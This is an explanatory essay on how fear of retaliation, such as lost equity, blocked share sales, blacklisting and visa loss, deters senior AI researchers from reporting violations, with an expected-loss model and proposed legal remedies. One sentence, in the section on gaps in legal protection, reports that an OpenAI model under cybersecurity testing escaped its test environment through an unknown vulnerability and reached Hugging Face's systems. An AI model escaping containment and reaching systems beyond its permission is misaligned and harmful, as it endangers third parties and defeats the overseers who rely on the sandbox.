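# How the risk of retaliation deters senior AI researchers from reporting violations, and how law can reduce it

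## Who sees violations inside an AI company, and why their silence matters

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing that one learned of through work. At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, the few people in a position to do this are mainly those who test the models, secure them or prepare what the company tells governments. They may also have a lot to lose, because much of their pay comes as company equity and few other employers do the same work. California passed protections for some of them in 2025, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), has been before the US Congress since May of that year. The effect of such laws depends on who has the information and what stops them from reporting it.

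### Terms

In everyday use, a whistleblower is a person, often an employee, who brings information about illegal or unethical conduct to the authorities or the press, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Statutes are narrower because each covers only certain industries, kinds of information and recipients. Someone who reports outside those limits may have no protection.

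A protected disclosure is a report for which the law protects the reporter from retaliation, based on its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets minimum rules for member states, is a typical example of such a law. Reporters qualify, even if they were mistaken, if they had reasonable grounds to believe at the time that the information was true and within the directive's scope. They must also have reported it through an internal channel, to a competent authority or, under further conditions, to the public.

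Retaliation is any harm an employer does to someone for reporting a concern. Dismissal is the obvious form, but the European Union's definition of retaliation includes "any direct or indirect act or omission" that causes unjustified detriment. On its face, this covers leaving someone out of a promotion round or a share sale.

A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they fear what will happen if they speak. An employee who takes a threat seriously may stay silent even if the employer would never carry it out, and GAO notes that retaliation also affects colleagues who witness it. Chilling effects are much harder to measure than retaliation because they produce no complainant or lawsuit.

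### What insiders see and outsiders do not

OpenAI's published procedures show roughly where the information is held. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs a suite of evaluations before a release and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. A score above such a level suggests that the model may have reached a higher risk tier. For biological and chemical weapons, for instance, tier 2 means that the model could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. To decide whether the model has reached a higher tier, the company also weighs tests by human experts and outside parties, and it describes the result as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

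A Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders who can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

People at each step know different things. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw the ability out. The testers know how hard they tried, the advisory group knows what it recommended, and the leadership knows whether it followed the advice. An evaluator might be the only person who could tell that someone designed a test to understate a dangerous ability, but might never find out that leaders released a model against the advisory group's recommendation.

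Security lapses are even harder to see from outside. OpenAI protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs. Anyone without access to those logs is unlikely to know if a copy has left the company. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident in several ways, including automated monitoring, user complaints, the press and "employee escalation". The company then decides for itself whether the law requires it to report the incident.

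In California, that law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The legal research group LawAI sets out its requirements in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework, a document describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risk.

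Anyone can read an AI company's safety framework, but checking that the company follows it takes inside knowledge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the company publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The public versions are redacted to protect details such as training methods, so readers have to trust that the redactions hide nothing that would change the conclusion.

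Statements to regulators are the category most closed to outsiders. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires them to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The law firm Paul Hastings notes in *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* that developers may submit these summaries confidentially. *SB 53* exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, along with incident reports and reports by certain employees, so a journalist cannot request a summary and look for errors. Only someone who has seen both a summary and the assessment behind it can know that the summary is misleading.

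AI companies do give outside researchers access, but on the company's terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, when the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it spent several weeks sharing records of its test runs with invited assessors, who recommended improvements to the method. That access is substantial, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a company can usually withdraw the access it grants, through its terms of service or by suspending an account.

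Everyone else relies mostly on what developers release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers. Their average transparency score was 47% for risks and 31% for the measures taken against them. SB 53 has since forced some disclosure, but someone still has to notice when a company breaks its new duties. LawAI describes the act's whistleblower provisions as an enforcement mechanism for the rest of it. If the few people who could notice a breach say nothing, the state may have no other way to learn of it.

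### How the pay works

Equity is a stake in a company, or a contract that pays out like one. Employees usually earn it over time, a process called vesting. Suppose a researcher receives 4,800 units that vest in equal monthly parts over four years. After 18 months, 1,800 units have vested and belong to the researcher. The other 3,000 are unvested, and researchers normally lose unvested units if they resign or are dismissed.

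OpenAI has used both restricted stock units (RSUs) and profit participation units (PPUs). An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met set conditions, mainly staying for a given time. A PPU is a contractual claim on part of a company's profits, so its value depends on how well the company does, even though its holder owns no share.

Shares in a private company don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff who want to sell their vested shares often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company lets them sell to chosen buyers. The company decides when to hold one and may decide who takes part. It can therefore hurt an employee financially by dismissing them, which ends vesting, or by excluding them from a tender offer, which leaves them unable to sell shares that may be worth a lot on paper.

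### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign a permanent promise not to criticise the company, and that they risked losing their vested equity if they refused. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes how his refusal and the press coverage brought a larger group together. AIWI is a non-profit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for stronger protections.

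*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024, was signed by 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names and six stayed anonymous. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name, while all four at OpenAI were anonymous. This is consistent with the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, but it cannot show how common that fear was, because the signatories were self-selected.

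They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
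3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise these concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that where an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first and should not release confidential material unnecessarily. They argued that until such a process exists, staff should remain free to go to the public. The signatories requested all four principles as voluntary commitments, which a company could decline or later drop. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline, which according to AIWI had been running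 since April.

"Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in their letter, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may create a clear risk without breaking any law. In a more recent case described by Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. US private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about a dangerous model often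 matches none of them.

SB 53 has closed part of this gap in California. A large developer now breaks state law if it departs from the framework it must publish or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, and LawAI concludes that any employee who reports such a violation is protected. Whether a departure is illegal may depend on which document the company has departed from. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that satisfies SB 53, and says that its older *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary document may still be lawful, unless it also makes one of the company's public statements false or misleading.

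### The claim to test

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse the AWPA in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published on 15 July 2026 by the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They note that US courts have not settled whether an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover unvested equity. They argue that this uncertainty may particularly deter the most senior staff, "who are both most able to spot violations and most exposed to the deterrent".

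The sentence is plausible, and many people who work on the subject would probably nod at it. But its authors want Congress to strengthen the bill, and the pay figures they give are for engineers in general, with no comparison of senior and junior staff. The claim also runs together three statements that need different evidence:

- Senior staff see more. Checking this means finding out which test results, logs and meetings people of different grades can reach, and who has reported violations in the past.
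- Senior staff stand to lose more. This is largely arithmetic about the size of their holdings, how much of it the company can withhold, and how soon they could find comparable work.
- The prospect of that loss keeps them silent. This is the hardest to establish, because someone who noticed a violation and said nothing rarely appears in any data.

The last statement does not follow from the other two. A researcher with a large unvested grant may already have sold enough shares to live on, may have offers from rival companies, or may be influential enough to get a problem fixed without a formal report. Legal remedies that restore lost equity will also do little for people who keep quiet out of loyalty or because they are unsure what they saw.

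Senior staff do not always see more than junior staff, because access to safety information depends on a person's duties rather than on grade or length of service. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has both seniority and access, but a senior researcher on an unrelated product may know less about a failed evaluation than the junior colleague who ran it. Most of the named signatories of the 2024 letter had held research or engineering posts, not executive ones. The executives who see most may have made the decision in question, in which case they would be reporting themselves.

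California's SB 53 limits its protection for reports of catastrophic risk to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", regardless of seniority. The scope of this definition is uncertain. LawAI thinks a court could read it to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

Outside evaluators are the clearest example of people who have access but not seniority. Gitau and colleagues themselves count these testers among the best-placed witnesses, because they may notice when a developer reports their results selectively. They hold no rank at the developer and usually have no unvested equity in it, but the developer can take away their access.

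## What a senior researcher can lose by speaking up

An employer can punish a researcher for reporting a violation by firing them. It may also decide whether they can sell shares they have already earned, and it may sponsor the visa that lets them live in the country. It has less power over their future jobs, because other employers decide whether to hire them.

### Salary and unvested equity

A dismissed researcher loses their salary until they find other work, so the size of this loss depends mostly on how long that takes. Health insurance can also end soon after dismissal. OpenAI (2024) told departing staff in its standard exit letter that their medical cover would end on the last day of the month they left, after which they could pay to continue it themselves.

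Equity makes up about half of pay at some companies. In voluntary self-reports cited by Gitau and colleagues, the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of equity a year, so a four-year grant would be worth about $1 million to $1.3 million before any change in the share price. These figures are rough, and a senior researcher's package may be much larger.

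The vesting schedule determines how much of an equity grant a dismissed researcher loses. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a holding company behind its staff equity, set out a common schedule. A quarter of each grant vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Someone with 4,800 units would have left with nothing after 11 months but with 1,300 units after 13. Each new grant had its own four-year schedule, so long-serving staff who kept receiving grants always had unvested units to lose.

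OpenAI could agree on different terms with individuals, and the first-year wait does not seem to apply to everyone now. Roytburg (2026) reported in *I'm just stuck* that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he described as vested.

OpenAI's exit agreements put pressure on departing researchers by threatening equity that had already vested. These researchers might otherwise be expected to speak most freely, because they lose the least from dismissal when resigning would forfeit their unvested equity anyway.

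### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI staff tended to assume that vested equity was theirs, in the same way as salary already paid, Vox reported in May 2024. The company's paperwork made it conditional. The exit letter told staff that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release that OpenAI attached offered them nothing new in return for signing. They would simply keep the units they had already earned, and in exchange they had to:

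- give up legal claims arising from their employment, expressly including claims over whistleblowing and retaliation;
- refrain from disparaging OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date;
- keep the terms of the agreement secret forever from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family;
- accept that OpenAI could recover the equity, along with its legal fees, if it proved that they had broken the agreement.

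On paper, former staff who signed the release could still give information to state and federal agencies and take part in investigations, although they gave up any money that an agency might win on their behalf. They could not criticise the company in public or explain to a former colleague what they had signed. In July 2024, a group of whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules.

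Most people signed the documents. The holding-company contract gave them 60 days to do so, but Vox found two cases in which the documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. When another employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

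One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers and any other sale the company arranged if he did not sign. He would keep his units but might not be able to sell them for years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, also refused. On 11 May 2024 he explained why in a thread about him on the online forum LessWrong. He found the equity hard to value but thought it was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He added that his family was doing fine and that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say.

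AIWI cites press estimates that the units were worth $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 in other assets, so he had not already cashed out enough to absorb the loss easily. Even after his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

AIWI also cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. Many of them may have had no criticism to make, so the estimate does not show how many people were silenced. But because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former staff were quiet because they had no criticism or because they had promised not to voice any.

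Vox published its first article on the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to AIWI. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology, which Vox reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

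Vox then obtained documents that contradicted these accounts. Kwon had signed an exit letter that stated the condition plainly. Altman had signed the holding-company contract, which contained the cancellation clause, on 10 April 2023. Vox asked how the clause could have got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. The contract is more than 50 pages long, so Altman may not have read every clause, but by signing it he approved the power he later said he hadn't known about.

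### What the contract allowed, and what OpenAI took

The cancellation clause was one of several terms in OpenAI's 2023 contract that gave the company power over vested equity.

| Situation | What the 2023 contract provided | What OpenAI said in May and June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee does not sign a release within 60 days | All their units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero" | It has not cancelled vested units and will not |
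| OpenAI removes a holder on certain listed grounds | It may cut their units to zero and reclaim some earlier payments | The same promise on vested units |
| A former employee still holds units | It may buy them back at any time, at fair market value | It will not enforce this and will revise its documents |
| OpenAI holds a tender offer | Its managing company decides who may sell, how much, when and at what price | Current and former staff will have the same sales limit |

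Vox described the second of these powers as applying to any employee the company dismissed. The wording is somewhat narrower, because dismissal alone was not enough. But one of the listed grounds was that OpenAI had decided "in good faith" that a person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, which a company could easily come to believe about a public critic.

Under the buyback power, which seems milder, a former employee would have received a fair price but could not have chosen when to sell, and would have lost any later growth. OpenAI was worth a little over $80 billion in mid-2024 and about $500 billion in October 2025, so someone bought out at the earlier date would have missed most of that rise.

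OpenAI retreated in two steps. On 23 May 2024, it told former staff in a memo viewed by CNBC that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where OpenAI had made such a promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees, so some may have remained bound. In June, OpenAI changed the rules on buybacks and tender offers.

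No public evidence shows that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's vested units. AIWI says Kokotajlo forfeited his, and he believed at the time that he had, but the memo covered people who had refused to sign. If his employment ended in April, when he announced his resignation, his 60 days had not yet run out when OpenAI backed down. It is therefore impossible to know whether the company would have carried out its threat against him.

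The threat worked without being carried out. For about five years, if Kwon's date is right, OpenAI could get staff to promise lifelong silence in return for keeping equity they had already earned. A law that only compensates people for lost equity would not have helped those who signed, because they kept theirs.

### Control over tender offers

Some former OpenAI employees faced limits on selling their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell, and OpenAI excluded those who had joined competitors. OpenAI had told Vox in May that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", which may have been true of those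 it allowed to sell.

Under the June policy, former staff, including those who work for competitors, have the same sales limit as current staff. Current staff still come first if holders want to sell more than investors have agreed to buy. CNBC noted that OpenAI had previously let current employees donate vested equity to charity, with tax benefits, and that the new policy did not settle whether former staff could take part.

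In later sales, the main restriction was how long people had held their equity or worked at the company. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank for $210 each, but only if they had received their stock units more than two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). For a sale planned in August 2025, sellers needed at least two years at the company (Fortune, 2025). Such rules apply whether or not someone has reported a concern, but they leave newer staff with no way to sell their shares.

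Staff also cannot easily arrange a sale themselves. OpenAI (2025) warns in a notice on unauthorised transactions that any transfer of its equity without written consent is void. The ban also covers pledging shares as loan collateral and signing contracts that promise them to a buyer later, and a breach may invalidate the equity itself. A dismissed researcher could hold millions of dollars in vested shares and be unable to use them to pay a lawyer.

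Many senior staff have nevertheless been able to sell large amounts of stock. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares, according to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. That would total about $2.25 billion, leaving an average of up to about $8 million for each of the others, before tax.

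Past share sales are probably the best reason to doubt that equity keeps the most senior people quiet. Someone who has already sold $30 million of shares may still want to protect the rest, but no longer needs them to live on. The pressure may be greater on a researcher two or three years into the job, whose wealth is mostly in unsold shares. People who joined OpenAI early have had more chances to sell than recent recruits, so a very senior researcher who arrived last year could be under more pressure than a junior one who arrived in 2021.

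Sayidali and colleagues argue that control over tender offers gives AI companies unusual leverage over their staff. OpenAI's 2024 policy reduces that leverage, but it is only a company policy. Courts would have to decide whether excluding someone from a tender offer counts as retaliation under the AWPA.

### What a stock market listing changes

Google DeepMind's parent is a public company. Google pays staff partly in stock, which they can keep or sell on the market, as Vox explains. A DeepMind researcher who reports a violation can still lose unvested stock, but can sell vested stock without needing the company to organise a sale.

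Other developers are also moving toward public listings. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic filed to go public in October. OpenAI has filed confidentially, according to Negi. A listing usually comes with a lock-up, a period when staff and early investors cannot sell their shares. After the lock-up ends, staff can sell their vested shares on the exchange, and the company loses the power to decide who may take part in a tender offer.

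Until then, staff may feel more exposed than before. Roytburg reported that Ho cannot sell his shares until OpenAI has listed and the lock-up has ended. Ho called them a "huge proportion of my net worth" and worried that their value could halve. He criticised the valuations of AI companies in public while still holding the shares, though he is not a whistleblower. But an employee in his position who discovered a violation shortly before a listing would know that reporting it might delay the sale or lower the price. They and their colleagues would lose money even if the company did not punish them.

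A stock market listing does not protect unvested grants, and it may make losing them feel worse because staff can see each day what the grants are worth. It also brings a new restriction, because US insider-trading law generally forbids people to trade on important information that the public does not have. A researcher who has just learned of a serious hidden violation may therefore be unable to sell shares before reporting it.

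Even after a company goes public, a researcher can lose vested shares if the stock plan lets the company cancel them for breaking a confidentiality or non-disparagement promise. This risk lasts until the researcher sells the shares, and perhaps longer if the company can reclaim the proceeds. Assessing a researcher's exposure therefore requires reading the stock plan and the grant agreement, as well as checking whether the shares have vested.

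### Future jobs

A researcher who leaves one frontier AI developer has few others to go to, and managers at these companies often know each other. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid employers from blacklisting someone for a protected disclosure. The ban would be hard to enforce when one manager privately warns another about a researcher, especially since companies rarely explain why they didn't interview someone.

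The people who signed the Right to Warn letter by name in June 2024 provide some evidence, and it is fairly reassuring. AIWI has traced what happened to them:

- Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies the internal workings of AI models.
- William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic.
- Carroll Wainwright left OpenAI in June 2024 and had a technical job elsewhere by August.
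- Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton lead non-profit research organisations.
- Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, runs an open-source software project. AIWI could not establish his current job.

One frontier developer hired two of the seven people and another kept a third, so public criticism does not automatically end a career in the field. But seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all of them chose to be named, perhaps because they were confident of finding work. They were also calling for better protections across the industry, which threatens an employer less than evidence that a particular executive misled a regulator.

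OpenAI's old rules on tender offers also made it more costly to move to a rival, the kind of employer most likely to offer similar work. The 2024 release barred former staff from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors. In such a small field, that might have ruled out many of the people a former employee starting a company would want to hire or raise money from. CNBC reported that OpenAI promised in a May 2024 memo not to enforce non-solicitation terms.

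### The right to stay in the country

For some researchers, the most serious loss would be the right to stay in the United States. Many staff at frontier developers who might report safety violations are there on temporary work visas, according to Gitau and colleagues. The most common is the H-1B, for skilled workers, but some staff hold the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, or the L-1, for staff transferred within a company.

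A dismissed researcher on an employer-sponsored visa usually has only a short time to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Leaving may disrupt a partner's and children's lives and undo years of progress towards permanent residence. Money paid after a long court case cannot easily make up for that. The employer may not need to dismiss the researcher, because it could instead decline to renew its petition, the application on which the visa depends.

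The immigration risk has little to do with rank. A senior researcher on an H-1B might lose the right to stay in the country as well as their job, while an equally senior colleague with citizenship or permanent residence does not face this risk. A visa holder made wealthy by a tender offer is still exposed, because they still need a sponsor.

As it stands, the AWPA does not mention immigration status. Its ban on discriminating "in any other manner" might cover an employer that withdraws a petition in revenge, but it would not let the researcher stay while a court decided. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment modelled on the POWER Act, a bill that would give temporary immigration protection to workers involved in labour disputes. It has two main parts:

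1. Withdrawing or failing to renew a visa petition in response to a protected disclosure would count as retaliation.
2. A worker who made a credible showing that retaliation had ended or endangered their status would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years. The government could renew both for as long as the retaliation complaint was pending.

The second part matters more because it would help people before they had won. Gitau and colleagues argue that protection should depend on filing a complaint, since a visa holder cannot wait for an investigation to finish. But their draft would delay protection until the Secretary of Homeland Security decided whether the worker's evidence was credible, and it sets no deadline for that decision. A worker could run out of time to stay in the country while waiting. Temporary protection that began on filing, and ended if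 the Secretary found the claim baseless, would prevent this, though it would also give people facing an ordinary dismissal a reason to file weak complaints.

Gitau and colleagues call the POWER Act a direct precedent, but it is itself only a proposal, so there is no record of how often people would use or abuse such protection. The amendment also depends on an immigration department that answers to the same government as the company's regulators. A researcher whose report embarrassed that government as well as the company might not want to rely on the amendment.

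## Estimating the expected loss from a report

A researcher who is thinking of reporting a violation cannot know whether the company will retaliate. A simple model can estimate the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, model the same choice for a worker who is being sexually harassed. Reporting may end the harassment and bring compensation, but her employer may also fire her, leaving her to rely on finding a new job or on unemployment benefits. In the model, she reports only if the expected gains are at least as large as the expected losses. For an AI researcher, the model would also have to include the equity she could lose.

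### The model

- *p* is the chance that the company retaliates by dismissing the researcher.
- *W* is the pay they lose while out of work.
- *U* is the unvested equity they forfeit, and *r* is the share of it that their next employer replaces.
- *V* is vested equity that they cannot yet sell, and *b* is the chance that the company blocks its sale after retaliating.
- *q* is the chance that they win a legal claim, and *a* is the share of the loss that the award covers.
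- *D* is today's value of a dollar paid when the case ends. It falls as the delay grows.
- *M* is the moral or social value they put on reporting, expressed as the most money they would give up to do it.

The loss if the company retaliates is:

*L* = *W* + (1 − *r*) × *U* + *b* × *V*

The researcher reports if:

*M* > *p* × *L* × (1 − *q* × *a* × *D*)

The right-hand side is the expected loss after allowing for a legal claim. The formula counts a blocked sale as a total loss, which may overstate the loss because the researcher might still be able to sell years later.

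### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A senior researcher earns a salary of $400,000 and has $6 million in equity that will vest over four years. They also have $4 million in vested equity that they cannot yet sell. Suppose they would be out of work for six months, their next employer would replace 60% of the unvested equity, and there is a 10% chance that the company would block the sale of their vested shares. If the company retaliates, they lose:

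- $0.2 million in salary;
- $2.4 million in unvested equity;
- $0.4 million for the risk to their vested shares.

The senior researcher would lose a total of $3.0 million from retaliation. With a 50% chance of retaliation and no legal claim, the expected loss is $1.5 million. A junior colleague with a $250,000 salary, $400,000 in unvested shares and no vested shares would lose $285,000, for an expected loss of about $140,000. The model therefore predicts that the senior researcher will report only if they value reporting about ten times as highly, in dollars, as the junior colleague would have to.

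The senior researcher's grant is realistic. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Origo's *Fizet a ChatGPT* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Four years at that rate comes to $6 million. The junior colleague's grant looks low. If they had $1.2 million unvested, which is closer to the Anthropic grants estimated earlier, their expected loss would be about $0.30 million, a fifth of the senior researcher's. The 50% chance of retaliation is a guess, though *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67% of a sample of well-known cases.

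The example also assumes that the researcher would otherwise have stayed for four years. Someone who was likely to leave after two would have collected only about half of the $6 million, so dismissal costs them less. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that some companies are dropping the first-year wait for vesting, which reduces what a new recruit can lose.

### How much a new employer would replace

The replacement share, *r*, has a large effect on the gap between the two colleagues.

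| Share of unvested equity replaced | Senior researcher's expected loss | Junior colleague's expected loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.30m | $0.26m | $3.04m |
| 60% | $1.50m | $0.14m | $1.36m |
| 90% | $0.60m | $0.08m | $0.52m |
| 100% | $0.30m | $0.06m | $0.24m |

An offer that replaced everything would remove more than four-fifths of the gap in the original example. It would probably also come quickly, which would reduce the lost salary.

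Some senior researchers are offered compensation for the equity they give up by leaving. Meta included it in packages when hiring from rival AI companies in 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Google and Meta have also offered researchers stock that vests unusually fast, sometimes letting them turn it into cash within months (Fortune, 2026). The pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners describes buying out unvested equity as normal practice for corporate executives.

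Older evidence suggests that new employers used to replace less of the equity that executives forfeited by leaving. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examines a change in US accounting rules that led 723 companies to let executives' stock options vest early. This allowed chief executives who left to keep, on average, about $0.8 million more in options. The paper estimates that a typical increase in early vesting (one standard deviation) raised the rate of voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. If new employers had been replacing all forfeited options, early vesting should have made little difference. But the data come from the mid-2000s, and the market for AI researchers is much more competitive.

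All of this evidence concerns people who chose to move. A company hiring someone away from a rival has to replace the equity that person would forfeit, or they may not leave. A dismissed researcher has already lost their equity, so a new employer has less reason to replace it unless other companies are competing to hire them. A researcher who can get an offer before reporting is in a much stronger position.

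A report may also make other employers less willing to hire the researcher. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, model employers who choose between candidates partly by how likely each is to become a whistleblower. Having reported one company is a strong clue that a candidate might report the next. The 60% in the example may therefore be too high for a known whistleblower, even if it is too low for a researcher whom Meta is trying to recruit.

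Outside options seem to affect whether people report. In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and paid benefits for fewer weeks. Dahl and Knepper found that the share of sexual harassment charges that the federal regulator judged to have merit then rose by 7 percentage points relative to other southern states. They infer that workers with weaker cases became more likely to stay silent because losing their jobs would now cost them more. Few senior AI researchers depend on unemployment benefits, so the result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size for them.

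The model also leaves out career damage that lasts beyond the six months without work, which may matter more to junior staff. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) argues that young employees at a start-up probably have more to lose in future job prospects than older workers close to retirement. Suppose that reporting cut both colleagues' salaries by 20% for the rest of their careers. A junior colleague with 30 years left would lose another $1.5 million, and a senior researcher with five years left another $0.4 million. The senior researcher's expected loss would then be about twice the junior colleague's, instead of ten times.

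### What each legal tool changes

Suppose the senior researcher has a 50% chance of winning a claim and would receive any award after three years. At a 10% annual discount rate, each dollar of the award is worth about 75 cents today. An award that covered only lost salary would reduce their expected loss by about $38,000, from $1.5 million to $1.46 million. An award that covered the whole loss would reduce it to about $0.94 million.

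Salary is 44% of the junior colleague's loss but only 7% of the senior researcher's. A law that restores only lost salary would therefore do little for the people with the most equity.

The first three rows of the table assume the researcher has no legal claim. The next three assume a claim with a 50% chance of success and a three-year wait, except where a row changes one of these values.

| Legal tool | What it changes | Senior researcher's expected loss |
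|---|---|---|
| Penalties that deter retaliation, or a channel that hides who reported | Chance of retaliation, *p* | $0.75m if *p* falls from 50% to 25% |
| An effective ban on blacklisting | Replacement share, *r*, and time out of work | $0.90m if *r* rises from 60% to 80% |
| A ban on excluding reporters from share sales | Chance of a blocked sale, *b* | $1.30m if *b* falls from 10% to zero |
| An award covering equity as well as salary | Share of the loss covered, *a* | $0.94m if *a* rises to 100% |
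| The same award with an easier standard of proof | Chance of winning, *q* | $0.65m if *q* rises to 75% |
| The same award with a faster decision | Delay, and so *D* | $0.82m if the wait falls to one year |

The model multiplies the chance of winning by the share of the loss that the award covers, so an easier standard of proof helps little if the award leaves out equity. In that case, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 75% would reduce the senior researcher's expected loss by only about $19,000.

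A financial reward compensates for the expected loss without reducing it. In Givati's model, the reward has to rise with the reporter's personal loss and with the chance that a true report fails. If only one report in ten led to a payment, a reward would have to be about $15 million to offset an expected loss of $1.5 million.

### Doubt, loyalty and futility

People decide whether to report based on how likely they think retaliation is, and they may be wrong. If the senior researcher thinks retaliation is 90% likely, they will act as if the expected loss were $2.7 million, even if the true chance is 20% and the expected loss is $0.6 million. A new law can make retaliation rarer without leading more staff to report violations if they haven't heard of the law or don't trust it.

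Loyalty to colleagues can reduce the value a person puts on reporting, or even make it negative. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, at least 14 stood to lose social standing by reporting, and fear of retaliation is known to have discouraged 13. At least 26 seem to have had moral reasons for reporting. Because everyone in the sample reported, it doesn't show how many other people these obstacles stopped. The model also doesn't account for losing the right to live in a country.

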